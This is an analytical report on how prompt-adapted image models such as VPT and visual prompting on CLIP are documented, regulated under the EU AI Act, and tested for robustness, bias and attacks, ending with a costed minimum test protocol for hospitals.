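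Common tools record which base model a developer adapted, but not how the adapted model was tested. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, lets developers name the base model and mark an upload as an adapter, a category that in practice also includes learned prompts. PEFT, a software library for training both adapters and prompts, saves a template model card alongside the trained parameters. Many of the card's fields start out as "More Information Needed", and developers can publish it without filling them in. Readers who see a link to a well-documented base model may then assume that somebody has tested the prompt too.

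The AI Act will require more for high-risk systems. Providers must explain in the technical documents how they used or modified pretrained components, and must include the monitoring plan. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

### Do the duties suit small adaptations?

The best argument for applying full duties to a small prompt is that its size is a poor guide to its effects. The European Parliament and Council say the high-risk requirements address bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and vulnerability to attack. Prompts can cause all of these. Eskandar and colleagues' prompted model looked robust until they included the prompt in the attack, and BadCLIP hides a backdoor in the prompt. An exemption for changes below 1% of the parameters would cover the most dangerous prompts as well as the harmless ones.

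Industry groups object to the duplication. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Device law already requires the maker to prove that the software works and to monitor its safety, so MedTech Europe argues that a separate AI assessment would add no meaningful check for patients. This is a good argument against two separate procedures, but it is less convincing against the tests themselves, because device law doesn't specifically require manufacturers to test for adversarial examples. The amended Act already makes the AI requirements part of the existing device assessment, which should remove some of the duplication.

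*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues more broadly that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mainly bought time. Testing is a serious burden for prompts, because training one may take an afternoon while finding 280 X-rays with a collapsed lung may take months. A hospital with 20 prompts for equally rare conditions would need about 5,600 positive cases to test them all to the same standard, so it might reasonably decide to keep using a worse model.

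Planning changes in advance is probably the best way to reduce this burden without dropping the tests. The supplier and hospital could agree on the test images and pass marks once, then apply them to each new prompt for the same task. They would need to replace some images from time to time, because a test set becomes less reliable each time developers use its results to choose between prompts.

The rules may also fail to cover adaptations that need testing. A shop that adapts CLIP to sort photographs of its customers by clothing may have no duty under the AI Act to audit it for bias, because Article 4a permits such audits but doesn't require them. Older medical products may stay exempt for years. Where the duties apply, a provider could test robustness only against mild blur and one weak attack and call the result "appropriate", at least until standards require more.

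EU lawmakers have not settled how far the AI Act should apply to medical devices. In December 2025, the Commission proposed exempting them from the high-risk requirements while keeping the power to add specific requirements later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that Parliament and Council rejected that change in May 2026. MedTech Europe now hopes to reopen the question in the revision of device law, on which Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026). The Commission also has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product rules protect people well enough to replace parts of the Act.

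## How much of this testing has reached prompt-adapted models?

Several studies have tested text prompts for robustness and bias, but only a few have tested VPT or VP. Most work on bias concerns text prompts or models whose weights have changed.

The table shows how many studies cover each kind of test. "Few" means one to three and "several" means four or more. The counts include the studies already described and those found in four searches of arXiv, a public archive of research papers. The searches were for VPT under corruption and shift, group fairness in VPT, attacks on VP, and the original paper on FairVPT, a version of VPT designed to reduce bias. Three of them covered only 2025 and 2026. None covered monitoring, field trials, or attacks on adapters and LoRA, so studies may well exist for the entries marked "not searched".

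| Kind of test | Full fine-tuning | Adapters and LoRA | Text prompts | VPT | VP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption and natural shift | Several | Several | Several | Few | Few |
| Attacks | Several | Not searched | Several | Few | Few |
| Bias by group | Several | Several | Several | Few | None found |
| Label-free monitoring | Several | Not searched | Few | Not searched | Not searched |
| Field trials | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |

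The monitoring studies in the first column tested conventional classifiers, some of which may not have started from a pretrained backbone. Some of the counts may also be too low, because they leave out methods that Xiao and colleagues mention only in passing. Their survey names 14 prompt methods for domain shift, nine for adversarial attacks and one, Local-Prompt, for detecting unfamiliar images. But most of the papers on them introduce a new method, whereas a developer who uses ordinary VPT or VP needs to know how the ordinary version fails.

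### Gaps in the main comparisons

Mai and colleagues compare the accuracy of 14 PEFT methods, including both versions of VPT, but their main robustness table covers only eight of them, none prompt-based. No appendix table reports robustness for the prompt-based methods, and the appendix comparison of two backbones on 12 datasets also leaves out VPT. VPT may be missing partly because the study also tests WiSE, which has no obvious equivalent for VPT.

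Chen and colleagues include prompts in their robustness benchmark, but only on the language side. Their prompt results are therefore not evidence about VPT, though they could easily be mistaken for it.

Xiao and colleagues find a similar imbalance in fairness work, most of which changes the text side of image-text models. They say researchers mostly evaluate prompts on VTAB-1k, ImageNet and FGVC, a group of datasets for telling apart similar classes, such as bird species or car models. They describe testing on realistic, varied data as "unexplored in VP".

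That description is too strong, because the same survey reports tests of VP on WILDS and on corrupted CIFAR images. VP beat both linear probing and full fine-tuning in some of the WILDS tests. *Enhancing Visual Prompting through Expanded Transformation Space and Overfitting Mitigation* (2025) also compared several VP methods on CIFAR images with 15 types of corruption. Its new method had a larger lead on the corrupted images than on ordinary ones. All these tests used stored images, so none of them was a field trial.

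### What recent studies add

The most useful new evidence on VPT comes from medicine. In *Toward Robust Medical Fairness*, Xia, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared their own prompt method with 18 existing methods and variants. They used CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder and averaged three runs of each method. They measured accuracy and differences between groups, both on familiar data and on images from other hospitals.

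In one test, the models were trained to recognise malignant skin lesions in the HAM10000 dataset and then tried on images from a Barcelona hospital. The table shows the gaps between men and women, in percentage points, for four of the methods. MaPLe learns prompts for both of CLIP's encoders.

| Method | AUC, HAM10000 | Equalized odds gap, HAM10000 | AUC, Barcelona | Equalized odds gap, Barcelona |
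|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 92.65% | 29.27 | 68.83% | 19.34 |
| FairVPT | 92.28% | 33.38 | 69.93% | 19.54 |
| CoOp | 90.45% | 35.64 | 69.54% | 15.22 |
| MaPLe | 92.19% | 28.94 | 72.51% | 19.43 |

AUC fell by 20 to 24 points for every method, far more than the differences between methods. The gap between men and women also narrowed, but part of this may have happened because the models became worse at the task, since a model that guesses is wrong equally often for both groups.

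Xia and colleagues compared FairVPT with VPT in five tests on familiar data, covering sex, race and skin type. FairVPT improved both fairness measures, equalized odds and demographic parity, in two tests. In the other three, it improved one measure and worsened the other.

The comparison tables for these results have no row for CLIP before adaptation, so they can't show whether the prompts created the gaps or CLIP already had them. The tables also contain five sets of three figures that each appear under two methods, which suggests copying errors, although none of these duplicates affects the rows above.

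*BadBone* (2026) found that tampering with a backbone can compromise the VP models that developers later build on it, and that the defences it tested were unreliable.

Other recent work on bias mostly adds to the better-covered columns. *FairEnc* (2026), for example, trains CLIP's encoders to detect glaucoma more fairly. When tested using text descriptions instead of a separately trained classifier, it had the best AUC for the worst-served group on every attribute. Bhosale and colleagues used LoRA to make medical reports fairer. Chen and colleagues put prompts inside the image encoder to reduce bias, but they tested them in a federated system with other corrections, so we can learn little about ordinary VPT from their results.

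### Why tests are scarce

Training a prompt can take less computation than testing it. For VTAB-1k, Mai and colleagues trained each model on 1,000 images for 100 passes, or 100,000 images counting repeats. Training a prompt takes about twice as much computation per image as classifying does, so one training run takes about as much as classifying 200,000 images. Testing the prompt on 10,000 images, each with 15 corruptions at five severities, requires classifying 750,000 images.

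Searching for good settings can reverse this comparison. *Facing the Elephant in the Room* (2024) describes trying ten learning rates and four weight decays for each task, with 800 training images. If each of those 40 runs lasts 100 passes, the search takes about as much compute as classifying 6.4 million images. A developer can avoid the search by reusing old settings, but that is risky because they may not suit the new task. When Jia and colleagues chose the prompt length for deep VPT separately on five datasets, it ranged from 5 to 200 vectors per layer.

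Labeling often costs more than computing, because an expert has to label the images from a new hospital. An outside tester may also need to know how the developer trained the prompt, which an incomplete model card won't include.

VPT is sensitive to the random seed, so one good result may not be repeatable and testing requires more runs. A researcher with a fixed budget then has to choose between testing more methods once and fewer methods several times.

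The usual benchmarks give researchers little reason to do this work. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) observes that most benchmarks for image-text models draw their test images from the same kind of data as the training images. A new prompt method can therefore score well without being tested on shifted images. Robustness tests often score the backbone rather than the prompt-adapted model, as Liu and colleagues did for six models. A developer may assume that the score still applies after adding a prompt.

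### What would it cost to test 50 prompts?

ImageNet-C has 15 corruption types at five severities, so testing one model on all of them takes 75 passes through the test images. Testing 50 prompts takes 3,750 passes, and training and testing each prompt with five random seeds brings the total to 18,750.

In the comparison of test-time defences described earlier, plain CLIP took 3.4 milliseconds per image. At that speed, on one machine, the tests would take:

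| Models tested | Passes | Time with 2,000 test images | Time with 50,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 75 | 9 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| 50 prompts | 3,750 | 7 hours | 7 days |
| 50 prompts, five seeds each | 18,750 | 35 hours | 37 days |

A hospital with a small test set can manage 18,750 passes, but they are a heavy computing load for a researcher who uses all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They become impractical for prompts that adapt to each image. R-TPT took 176 milliseconds per image in the same comparison, so a single 75-pass test on 50,000 images would take more than seven days.

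Fixed text prompts take much less compute to test because they don't change the image embeddings. The tester can run each corrupted image through the encoder once, store the embedding and compare it with the class vectors from any number of prompts. If all 50 prompts use the same test images, 75 passes through the image encoder cover every prompt and seed. If each prompt has its own test images, the total is 3,750 passes, and the extra seeds add almost no compute. VP and VPT need all 18,750 passes because they change what happens inside the encoder.

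Testers short on time should cut severities before corruption types. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 13.0% with Gaussian noise to 55.0% with changed brightness. TDA, a method that adapts CLIP during use, lowered accuracy with Gaussian noise to 9.6% but raised it on pixelated images from 33.0% to 38.8%. Average accuracy rose only from 25.7% to 25.8%. Testing all 15 types at one severity would reveal these differences with a fifth of the passes needed to test all five severities.

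### Do existing methods carry over?

A prompted model takes in an image and returns class scores like any other classifier, so tests that use only images and final outputs need no special methods for it. A tester can measure accuracy on foggy photographs or compare error rates between groups without knowing that the model has a prompt. The same is true of drift tests on predicted classes and of attacks such as RayS, which need only the labels the model returns.

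Tests that depend on a model's internals have to account for the prompt. A gradient attack has to include it, as the experiments with ADAPT showed. A monitor that compares embeddings needs new reference figures when a VP or VPT prompt changes. Even a simple corruption test can go wrong with VP if the tester corrupts the learned border along with the photograph.

The results of earlier tests carry over to prompted models less well than the methods do. Li and colleagues compared visual prompting on three adversarially trained backbones and found no clear relationship between differences in the backbones' performance and differences in the prompted models' performance. A developer who picks the backbone with the best published robustness score may therefore not get the most robust prompted model.

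Results don't transfer reliably between adaptation methods either, even when their accuracy is similar. Mai and colleagues found that most PEFT methods gave different predictions for about 20% of images in a dataset of eye scans and another of textures. The figure was about 35% in a third dataset, where the model judges distances in a simulated environment.

Differences of that size can easily hide a change in bias. Suppose two models are equally accurate on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom belong to a small group, but the second model makes 20 more errors in the small group and 20 fewer among everyone else. Its accuracy is 20 points lower for the small group and about two points higher for the other 900 patients. This requires the models to give different answers for only 40 patients, or 4%.

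Li and colleagues found that pixel prompts trained on ordinary backbones look like random noise. Those trained on robust backbones show recognisable shapes and textures, but a developer still can't tell from inspecting them which patients the model will misdiagnose.

### A minimum protocol

The evidence supports five basic tests for a prompt-adapted model. This protocol combines results from separate studies, and researchers still need to try it as a whole.

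The computing times below are rough estimates for the hospital that trains VPT on 10,000 X-rays for 100 passes. They are based on 2,000 labelled test images and 3.4 milliseconds per prediction. Actual training may take longer because the computer also has to load images and store intermediate results.

| Step | Likely cost for one prompt |
|---|---|
| Test the assembled model on ordinary, corrupted and field images | About 9 minutes of computing for 75 corruptions, plus the time to collect and label field images |
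| Train and test it with five random seeds | About 9 hours of training and 45 minutes of corruption tests |
| Attack it through the prompt and any defence | About 25 minutes for 100 steps of PGD, more for AutoAttack, plus an engineer's time to set up the attack |
| Audit it by group before and after adaptation | Less than a minute of computing, but possibly months of collecting labelled cases |
| Reset the monitoring baselines | Less than a minute for 10,000 stored reference images, with no new labels |

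Testing should start with the exact prompt, output layer and preprocessing that the hospital will deploy. Corrupted images show which kinds of damage the model can't handle, but the hospital also needs real images from its own machines. If it can label only a few hundred, it should choose them from the conditions it expects most often and those where errors would do the most harm.

Five seeds give a much better idea of the variation between training runs than three. If the standard deviation is 1.6 points, as it was for one fine-tuning method on photographs of wild animals, the 95% margin of error for the average is about 4 points with three runs and 2 points with five. The hospital will deploy only one of the five prompts, so it needs that prompt's own score as well as the average. It can use the average and spread to judge what to expect when it retrains the prompt later. If the hospital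 picks the best of the five, it should measure that prompt again on images not used to choose it.

The tester should compute the attack's gradients through the whole deployed system and repeat the test at several perturbation limits to check that the attack is working. A system that isn't exposed to deliberate attacks may not need AutoAttack, but a short PGD test takes little enough compute to run on every prompt.

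The bias audit needs a fair baseline from before adaptation. For CLIP, this can be the original model with a hand-written prompt. A ViT without suitable classes needs a simple output layer, which the developer can train on the same images as the prompt. If the baseline already shows a gap between groups, the gap probably comes from the backbone or the data, and changing the prompt alone may not fix it. If the gap appears only after adaptation, the developer should look first at the prompt and its training.

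Testing both models on the same patients makes the comparison more precise. Suppose each model finds about 85% of diseased patients in a group, and the audit includes 230 such patients. If the two models differ in whether they are right for 10% of them, the 95% margin of error for the change is about

1.96 × √(0.10/230) = 4 percentage points.

With a separate set of 230 patients for each model, the margin would be about 6.5 points. The hospital can also reuse the same labelled images to test later prompts, as long as it replaces some of them from time to time.

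Resetting the monitoring baselines is the easiest step, provided the hospital has kept suitable reference images. Otherwise, it would have to collect new ones after the switch, perhaps for several weeks, and any fault present during that time could become part of the new baseline.
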